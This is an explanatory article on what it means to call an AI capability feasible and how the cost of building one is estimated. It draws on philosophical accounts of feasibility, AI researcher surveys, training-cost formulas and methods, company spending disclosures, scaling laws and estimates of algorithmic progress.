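# How cost estimates bear on whether an AI capability can be reached

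## What does it mean to call an AI capability feasible?

To call an AI capability feasible is to claim that people could build a system that does a stated task, such as proving a theorem, keeping a company's books or wiring a new house. Researchers, companies and governments often make such claims, and much of the argument over them is about how much the system would cost to build and run, and who would pay. Cost estimates settle some disputes about feasibility but are irrelevant to others, because people use the word for at least three different claims.

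Whether an AI system can do a job, whether someone will pay for it, and whether it is worth paying for are separate questions. Suppose a shop needs a program to track its stock, and an experienced programmer offers to write it for $5,000. An AI system can write it to the same standard by producing thousands of drafts and testing them against each other, but the computing costs $50,000. The system can therefore do the job at that price. Someone might pay it. The company that built the system might do so once to show it off, and so might a shop that needs the program by morning when no programmer is free. But it isn't worth paying for if an ordinary shop can hire the programmer, since the shop would spend an extra $45,000 for the same program.

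These answers can change independently. If the bill fell to $4,000, the system would become worth using, though it could do nothing new. Investors sometimes pay for attempts at things that turn out to be impossible. A capability may also be well worth its price in use while nobody pays to develop it, as could happen with a system that would write the program for $50 but would first take $20 billion to develop. People who miss this end up arguing about different questions. One says that AI cannot do a certain job because it costs ten times as much as a worker, and another replies with a recording of an AI system doing the job. Both can be right, because the wage comparison is about whether the system is worth using and the recording is about whether it can do the job.

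### Success, given a serious attempt

With unlimited money and time, people could probably do most things that break no law of nature, so anyone who calls a capability feasible usually means more than that it can be done at some price. Philosophers have tried to say what more they mean, mostly with politics and ethics in mind. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, start from the principle that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible for them, and then look for a meaning of "feasible" that makes the principle correct.

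Feasible means more than possible. Neither logic nor physics prevents someone with no medical training from successfully performing delicate brain surgery, yet nobody would call the surgery feasible for him. Something can also be feasible but unlikely. Brennan and Southwood describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday morning and miss his daughter's hockey game. He could go without much difficulty, and is unlikely to be there only because he is unlikely to try. Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", which excludes the untrained person's surgery but includes the father's going to the game.

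Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, start from the similar rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They treat feasibility as a yes-or-no matter for some purposes and as a matter of degree for others, with an outcome being more feasible when an attempt at it is more likely to succeed. The word "reasonable" in the definition doesn't specify how likely success must be, and philosophers have argued over whether there should be a threshold at all. Chahboun defends having one in *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as ‘conditional probability’*.

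The conditional account suits AI well, because laboratories are often in the father's position. They could probably build some system and see no profit in it. For AI the condition needs two additions, a budget and a date, and the quantity of interest becomes:

P(success by date T, given that a competent group tries with budget B)

A capability is feasible, relative to that group, budget and date, if this probability clears a bar fixed in advance. The chance that the thing will actually happen is a different number:

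P(it happens by T) ≈ P(someone tries with budget B) × P(success by T, given that they try)

Suppose a billion-dollar attempt to build a capability would have an 80 percent chance of success by 2030, and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone commits the money in time. The chance of reaching the capability by that route is then 8 percent. Two forecasters may agree about every fact, yet one says 80 percent and the other 8 because the first assumes the attempt is funded and the second includes the chance that it isn't. A larger budget makes an attempt more likely to succeed but less likely to be funded.

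The main difficulty with the account is deciding what counts as a serious attempt. This is clear for the father, who has to get up and go. For an AI capability, "trying" might mean one large computation with known methods, or it might mean ten years of research by thousands of people, with most of the projects failing. Even the amateur surgeon's operation looks much more feasible if his attempt can include a decade of medical training. The more time and effort an attempt can include, the more capabilities count as feasible, from very few for a single try next month to almost all for a long enough attempt.

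The conditional account also assumes that people try, so it leaves out whatever keeps them from trying. It doesn't distinguish a laboratory that is unwilling to try from one that cannot raise the money. If a laboratory cannot raise a billion dollars, its managers learn very little from being told that it would succeed if it spent a billion. The problem is worse for projects that need many parties. *Feasibility: individual and collective* argues that some demands on groups look feasible but are not, and for that reason replaces the conditional account with a "constrained" one. A frontier AI project needs investors, chip makers and electricity suppliers as well as researchers. Getting them all to take part may be the hardest step, and the conditional account assumes it has already happened. These problems don't refute the conditional account, but they do mean that "feasible" has no definite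 meaning until somebody specifies the group, the budget and the date.

### How published milestones build in cost

Some of the best-known AI forecasts specify these things, at least in part. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers periodically since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One part covered 39 tasks, including folding laundry and coding an entire payment-processing site from scratch. The questionnaire defined a task as feasible if, having chosen to do it, "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". It told respondents to ignore whether any lab would make that choice.

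This is almost the philosophers' definition. It specifies who is trying (a laboratory with the most resources available) and how long the attempt may last, and it leaves out willingness. The respondents supplied the probabilities, each giving three pairs of a year and a probability for every task. The definition limits spending only to what the richest laboratories have and sets no condition on the cost of running the system afterwards, so the $50,000 stock program would meet it.

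It would not meet the survey's better-known definition, that of "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues say is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". They tell respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to leave out tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Under this definition, machines could match or beat people at everything and still fall short because one task cost more by machine than by human labor. The reason for the price condition appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the survey's first edition, which 352 researchers answered. According to the report, profound social consequences would follow if machines did every task more cost-effectively. An economist studying the effects of AI needs the price condition, but someone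 worried about what a single well-funded group could do with a capable machine might prefer to leave it out.

Other surveys have left out the cost condition. In the questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to researchers, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), high-level machine intelligence is a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition shares its name with AI Impacts' but also differs in covering most professions rather than every task and in setting the standard at a typical person. Because of these other differences, comparing the dates from the two surveys would not show how much the cost condition matters.

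AI Impacts' price condition does not specify whether "more cheaply" covers only the cost of running the machines or also a share of the cost of developing them. The choice could determine whether machines count as cheaper at a rare task, but it hardly matters for a task that millions of people do every day, because the development cost is spread over so many uses.

The dates forecast in these surveys have changed a lot. AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026 and announced them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents answered in December 2024, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so their answers were more than 18 months old on publication. Their combined forecast gives an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Respondents to these surveys give much later dates for "full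 automation of labor", the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. The figures below for 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Year of answers | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of every occupation being automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

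The price condition cannot explain the gap between the two milestones in the 2023 questions, because it applies to both. Grace and colleagues defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can accomplish it "better and more cheaply than human workers", and followed this with the same instruction to think of feasibility rather than adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should, on the face of it, nearly coincide.

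Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to, and so answered whether employers would pay for machines to do the work instead of whether machines could do it. The word "occupation" may still have made respondents think of costs, because robot bodies are expensive, but the definitions give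 no reason to apply the price condition to only one of the questions. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 edition are also unsure of the cause.

The dates are uncertain for other reasons too. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that a combined forecast also depends on how analysts choose to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then merge the curves. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited to the 2024 edition replied, and according to Portfolio, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The shift toward earlier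 dates is better supported than any single date, because even the longer 2023 estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### The quantities in a cost estimate

Estimates of what a capability costs rely on a few terms. Compute is the amount of calculation a job uses, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed, is easy to confuse with FLOP. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second and uses a third of its capacity for useful work performs about 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP in thirty days. Ten thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

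AI uses compute for training and inference. In training, a computer adjusts the numbers that make up a model, often many billions of them, until the model predicts its training data well. Each such computation is called a training run, and the one that produces the released model is the final run. Inference is running the finished model to do a task. The developer pays for the final run once, but someone pays for inference every time the model is used. The $50,000 in the stock program example was for inference.

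Algorithmic progress is the yearly rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had halved every 16 months, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of eight in four years. This figure covers one task and one period, and rates for other kinds of model can differ considerably.

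Effective compute puts hardware, money and methods into one number. *Transformative AI and Compute* takes the breakdown from a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which three factors multiply:

effective compute = (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent) × (gain from better algorithms since a base year)

If chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar, a developer triples its budget, and new methods halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, although the physical number of operations rises only sixfold. Forecasters like the measure because it lets them compare systems from different years. It relies on the simplifying assumption that better methods multiply compute by the same factor at every scale and for every task. Effective compute also doesn't measure ability directly, so forecasters need a way to link the two,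 such as the fitted formulas known as scaling laws.

One popular measure of ability is the time horizon. Evaluators collect tasks, record how long skilled people take to do each one, and measure how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The measure doesn't include cost, so two models with the same horizon may cost very different amounts to run, and we can't tell from the horizon alone whether either is cheaper than the person.

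Development cost is everything spent on creating a capability, including staff, experiments and failed runs as well as the final run. Cost of use is the cost of having the existing system attempt a task. If some attempts fail, each success costs more than a single attempt. A system that costs $100 million to develop and then does a job for $50 less than a person would charge recovers its development cost after two million jobs. The system that writes the stock program for $50,000 can never recover its development cost by competing with the $5,000 programmer, because it loses another $45,000 on each sale at his price.

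## How is the cost of building a capability estimated?

Developers seldom publish what a model cost them, so outsiders usually start from something easier to find out, the amount of calculation in the final training run. Two formulas turn that amount into money:

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price of one chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful work, and it stays well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

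IFP, an American think tank, gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, for example, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If the run used A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, each chip could do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. At 35 percent utilization, that is about 3.9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour, so a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, rounding IFP's figure, takes about 51 million chip-hours. A cluster of 25,000 chips would finish in 85 days. The run costs $51 million at $1 per chip-hour and $102 million at $2.

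Utilization is hard to know from outside, and halving it doubles the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, assumes utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training on the H800, a later Nvidia chip, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The highest cost within those ranges is almost five times the lowest. Utilization is lower still in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the work is generating those attempts. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and at 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

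### What an hour of chip time costs

The prices of $1 and $2 are round numbers. The real price depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips, and on how it accounts for chips it will keep using after the run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University provide the reference method for such estimates in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They price training in three ways.

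Their preferred approach charges a run for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues assume a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is about 28 percent, and calculate:

start value = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortized cost ≈ start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

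An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Adding the rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66, and adding the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, so one installed chip costs about $30,600. When the run starts two years later, the chip is worth about $16,100 and is losing value at a yearly rate of 0.32 (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 59 cents an hour. At that rate, the 51 million chip-hours of the GPT-4-sized run cost $30 million before electricity. Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for GPT-4, including electricity.

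The rental approach multiplies chip-hours by what cloud companies charged at the time. Its results are about twice as high on average, partly because a cloud company adds a profit margin. It probably overstates what the largest developers pay, since they own their chips or negotiate private deals. Cottier and colleagues normally use the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, because some of the quotes they got from cloud companies were far below the list price.

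On average, chips make up 44 percent of the amortized cost of a final training run, other server parts 29 percent, networking 17 percent and electricity 9 percent. Electricity is a minor expense, but a developer may still struggle to get enough of it in one place.

The most inclusive approach used by Cottier and colleagues adds the cost of staff and of all computing before and after the final run. It needs much more information, and they applied it to only four models. To include the extra computing, they multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. For staff, they counted the contributors named on each model's paper, guessed how much of their time each had given, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year including shares. By this method, staff account for 29 to 49 percent of development cost, hardware for 47 to 64 percent and energy for 2 to 6 percent.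 Without shares, the staff portion is 19 to 33 percent. Counting all of development raises the hardware cost of GPT-4 to $90 million.

### How far off the estimates may be

For models trained on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 0.3 to 4 times the amortized estimate. GPT-4's final run could therefore have cost between $12 million and $160 million. The interval is wider, 0.2 to 5 times, for models trained on Google's TPUs, because Google does not sell these chips and their cost must also be estimated.

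Very few developers have published enough to check the method. Meta did for OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. According to the training log, the model cost about $2,500 an hour to train for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental approach gives $1.5 million and the amortized approach $700,000. For BLOOM, an open model built with a public grant, the final run likely cost about $1.2 million, which is between the rental and amortized estimates. These checks suggest that the method gets the scale right, though both models were far smaller than GPT-4.

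Estimates of growth are more reliable, because an error that affects every model equally, such as too low a price for servers, doesn't change the trend. Cottier and colleagues looked at 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. The amortized cost of a final run rose 2.4 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and the rental approach gave 2.5. The rate depends on which models are included, and is about 3 without the TPU models. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that costs rose about 3 times a year across 124 systems but only 1.6 times a year among the 25 largest.

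For the closed models of 2026, the public has little more than press estimates. The news site Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost of training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, at $500 million to $1 billion. The estimate assumes 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, which gives between $540 million and just over $1 billion. Its accuracy depends on the reported chip count and duration. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million would give about $860 million by September 2026, which is inside Infobae's range. But Infobae's hourly prices resemble rental prices, and a trend in rental costs would give roughly twice that amount, so Astra may have been cheaper than the rental trend implies.

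### What the final run leaves out

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs at three companies with each company's total spending on computing for research and development. Their figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these two companies' final runs with the formula above.

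| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending went on one model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Even so, only very large errors would turn any of these shares into a majority.

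Cottier and colleagues' factor of 2.2 implies a much higher share, about 45 percent. The factor covers the development of one model, while a company's yearly spending also includes basic research and projects that led nowhere. The company-wide share is the better guide to what a new capability will cost, because nobody can know in advance which projects will prove unnecessary.

Newer company accounts give larger totals but not the cost of any one model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides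 the bill among these uses, so outsiders cannot work out what a particular Claude model cost.

The accounts do allow a check on staff costs. According to figures that Epoch AI collected, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff therefore made up 25 percent of the combined total at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. Both shares are slightly below Cottier and colleagues' range, although the staff figures include employees who do no research. Researchers now also use AI agents to write code, an expense that has grown since Cottier and colleagues' study. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

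The best-known case of people mistaking a partial cost for a total involves the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek estimated a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending each year, as if DeepSeek had acquired all its knowledge for that sum.

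The figure is plausible for what it covers. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations (FLOP) per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing this in 2.788 million chip-hours implies that the H800s averaged about 33 percent of their usual peak speed, a utilization within Denain and Wu's range.

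A fair comparison is between V3's final run and another final run at the same rental price. At $2 an hour, the GPT-4-sized run costs $102 million, 18 times as much as V3's. About a factor of three of that difference comes from the H800's higher speed, and most of the rest from V3's smaller number of operations. DeepSeek had therefore made training much cheaper, but by far less than the comparison with yearly budgets suggested. Cottier and colleagues' factor would put the cost of all the computing behind V3 at $7 million to $22 million, and the shares in the table would put it at $25 million to $58 million. Both ranges are estimates rather than measurements of what DeepSeek spent, and both leave out staff.

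### The cost of repeating a known result

A developer that repeats someone else's result can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu describe several ways this happens. Ideas spread through papers and rumors. A competitor can train its model on a leading model's output, or study that model's behavior to infer how it was built. Knowing that something is possible also helps a laboratory decide where to concentrate. A follower that knew exactly what to do would pay only for the final run, which made up a tenth of OpenAI's research computing bill in 2024.

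If followers save this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of a leader's. MiniMax fits, and Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies, each with wide error ranges, are too few to settle the matter. The shares are also an indirect test, because measuring the savings would require comparing models of equal ability. Z.ai's whole research computing bill was about one twenty-third of OpenAI's, so it could have saved a great deal by following even while dividing its money in the same way.

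Waiting also makes it cheaper to reproduce a capability. If hardware improves at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, a fixed amount of computing costs 38 percent as much after three years, and algorithmic progress also reduces the amount needed. Followers may not have to wait that long to match a leader's test scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. That lag is based on scores on Epoch's index of test results and doesn't measure the cost of catching up.

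The cost of being first also includes other laboratories' failed attempts. Suppose four laboratories each spend $1 billion on a different approach to the same problem and one succeeds. The successful laboratory records a cost of $1 billion, but the four together spent $4 billion to find a method that worked. A fifth laboratory might then copy it for $100 million. Someone judging beforehand whether the capability was feasible should have counted the full $4 billion, or else $1 billion with a one-in-four chance of success.

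### The run and the data center

Buying the hardware costs far more than a single training run on it. At $30,600 per installed chip, the cluster of 25,000 A100s in the example costs $765 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortized cost of the final run. The amortized cost is lower because the run occupied the hardware for only a few months and the owner could use it for other work afterwards.

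Newer sites cost much more. A typical AI data center with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These figures come from Epoch AI's model of a hypothetical American site, connected to the grid and filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Spread over the life of the equipment and including the cost of capital, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. It would be $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. At $8.5 billion a year, a training run that used the whole site for 100 days would cost about $2.3 billion.

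Infobae reports that a GB200 rack, which holds 72 chips, draws 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power a little over 500,000 chips. If Astra's 100,000 chips were of this kind, the figures above put the cost of the facilities for them at roughly $7 billion, compared with an estimated $500 million to $1 billion for the training run. OpenAI did not have to raise the $7 billion itself to train Astra if someone else was willing to build the site and rent it out.

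### Choosing the figure for a feasibility judgment

The estimates for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on what they include.

| What the figure includes | Estimate for GPT-4 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final run on owned hardware, with electricity | $40 million | What would one more such run cost an owner of the chips? |
| Final run on rented chips | $51–102 million | Could a group without chips afford to repeat a known method? |
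| Hardware for the whole of development, without staff | $90 million | What would a similar project need for computing? |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | Who could build the cluster? |

The budget in a feasibility claim should match the kind of attempt. For a first attempt, it has to cover experiments, staff and probable failures. Someone who counts only the cost of the final run will greatly overestimate how many groups could succeed. For a repeat attempt, the cost of the final run is a reasonable lower limit, and the cost of a leading laboratory's whole research program is too high an estimate. The purchase price of the hardware affects how many groups can try at all. If the data center has not been built, construction time also affects how soon they could succeed. The growth rate of 2.4 times a year helps estimate how large a run someone may be willing to pay for in a later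 year.

Because of these error ranges, the figures support only rough judgments. If an estimate of $40 million could be wrong by a factor of three or four, it can show that a group with $1 billion could afford the run and that a group with $1 million could not, but it can't settle the question for a group with $60 million. These estimates are also all for existing models, whose training compute outsiders can at least approximate. For a capability that nobody has built yet, the FLOP required is unknown, and an estimate of it may be wrong by much more than a factor of four.

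## Does more spending produce more capability?

More spending on training has reliably produced models that predict text better. It is harder to tell in advance whether more spending will produce a particular capability, because nobody has a formula for calculating a model's success at a given task from how well it predicts text. The money pays for larger training runs, but much of it goes to finding better methods, which change how much a run of a given size can achieve.

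### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs so that they can predict the result of a larger one. The best-known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced a model named Chinchilla. After training more than 400 models of different sizes, they fitted this formula:

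L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens of training text. L is the prediction error. To measure it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average over a large amount of text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from the model's finite size and the finite amount of data.

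Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.937. Making both the model and the data ten times as large would take a hundred times as much compute and lower the predicted error to 1.814. On the A100 chips of the GPT-4 example, at $2 per chip-hour, the cost would rise from about $3 million to $300 million.

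That spending halves the part of the error above the 1.69 floor and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 14.4 percent to 16.3 percent. Halving that part of the error again would take another hundredfold increase in spending, to $30 billion at the same prices.

The constants are less certain than they look. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from a figure in the DeepMind paper and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. With their constants, the same hundredfold increase removes about 56 percent of the excess error, so the general conclusion still holds. Developers also treat this kind of error as a serious measure of progress. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models (the same error, expressed as e raised to the power L) improved over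 the years and has proposed using it to track the pace of AI development.

### From prediction to tasks

The formula for prediction error doesn't predict which tasks a model can do. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model with 13 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 10 percent of the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, got it right 80 percent of the time. Prediction error fell smoothly over the same range of sizes. From the error curve alone, someone could have predicted the larger model's error quite well, but not its accuracy at addition.

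One reason for such jumps is that many tasks have several steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a twenty-step task 12 percent of the time, if errors are independent. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. A modest improvement per step can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually works. To predict when this will happen, a forecaster needs to know how many steps the task has and how reliable the model will be at each, which a scaling law doesn't show.

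Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to relate compute to tasks more directly. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer had used nearly the same methods at several sizes, so differences in ability came mostly from compute. When they plotted each model's time horizon against its training compute, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within families, and 95 percent after they corrected for models whose size was badly matched to their training data.

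Whitfill and colleagues estimate the slope at about 0.45, so a hundred times the compute lengthens the time horizon about eightfold, for example from fifteen minutes to two hours. This is some of the best evidence that compute itself improves ability at tasks, but it is limited. They had only two model families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. They measured the Llama models on tasks from METR, which developed the time horizon, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other test scores. A time horizon is also an average over many tasks, mostly in software, so we can't tell from a predicted two-hour horizon whether a model will be able to do a particular two-hour job.

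### What better methods contribute

Developers improve their methods while they increase their spending, so a newer model usually benefits from both. To separate the two effects, researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the standard estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used more than 200 results on text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of nearly 3 each year. Their 95 percent interval is five to fourteen months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 each year. They attributed more of the improvement over this period to growing compute than to better methods.

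Epoch AI published a higher estimate in December 2025, about 6 times a year with a very wide range, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5 from their work on time horizons. The difference between 3 and 6 matters a great deal to forecasters because, over four years, 3 times a year compounds to a factor of 81 and 6 times a year to almost 1,300. But the estimates are too uncertain to establish a disagreement, and there may be no single rate to measure.

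Ho and colleagues' results implied that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other inventions from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

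They traced most of the missing gain to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage is small in small models and becomes enormous as compute increases. After allowing for this, they could account for a gain of 6,930 times. This dependence on scale contradicts the assumption behind effective compute, that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. A university group training small models has benefited much less from a decade of new methods than the headline rate suggests. A laboratory gets the full benefit only if it spends enough to train at large scale.

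The saving also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) covers distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's output. Training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, cut the pretraining compute (the compute for the first, largest stage of training) by several times on one test and by orders of magnitude on another. The table gives scores for R1 and some of the smaller models trained on its output. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier contest problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

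| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Judging by MATH alone, a developer could shrink R1 by a factor of 25 and lose little performance, but on AIME the smallest model loses almost two-thirds of R1's score. Anyone who claims that a new method makes a capability ten times cheaper therefore has to specify the capability.

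Better methods also cost money to find. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, the time horizon grows for two reasons:

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The paper assumes that researchers find better methods by running experiments, so that in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute, where "growth" means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm. If the growth of a laboratory's research compute fell by half, the growth of its models' time horizons would then also fall by half, or by about 45 percent when researchers' labor is included as a separate input. The assumption is open to dispute, and the paper acknowledges that it rules out a case some researchers expect, in which AI systems do the research and speed up progress without needing more chips. If the assumption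 is right, dividing the credit for progress between compute and methods doesn't show how much of that progress depended on spending, because much of both did.

### The case of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably took less training compute, yet it was clearly the better model. On GPQA, for example, OpenAI reported 71.4 percent for GPT-4.5 and 85.7 percent for GPT-5. Much of the improvement came from training the model to reason through a problem before answering, a method OpenAI had introduced with o1 in September 2024. In Epoch AI's view, spending more on this method was at that point a cheaper way to improve a model than a larger initial training run.

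A model with a more expensive final training run isn't always better, but GPT-5 is weak evidence against the broader claim that spending produces capability. The cost of its final run excludes the research OpenAI needed to learn how to train models to reason. Some of the cost also moved from training to use, because a model that reasons at length needs more compute for each answer. Epoch AI expected the saving in training compute to be temporary. Once a lab has made the cheap gains from a new method, larger training runs again become the best way to improve, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

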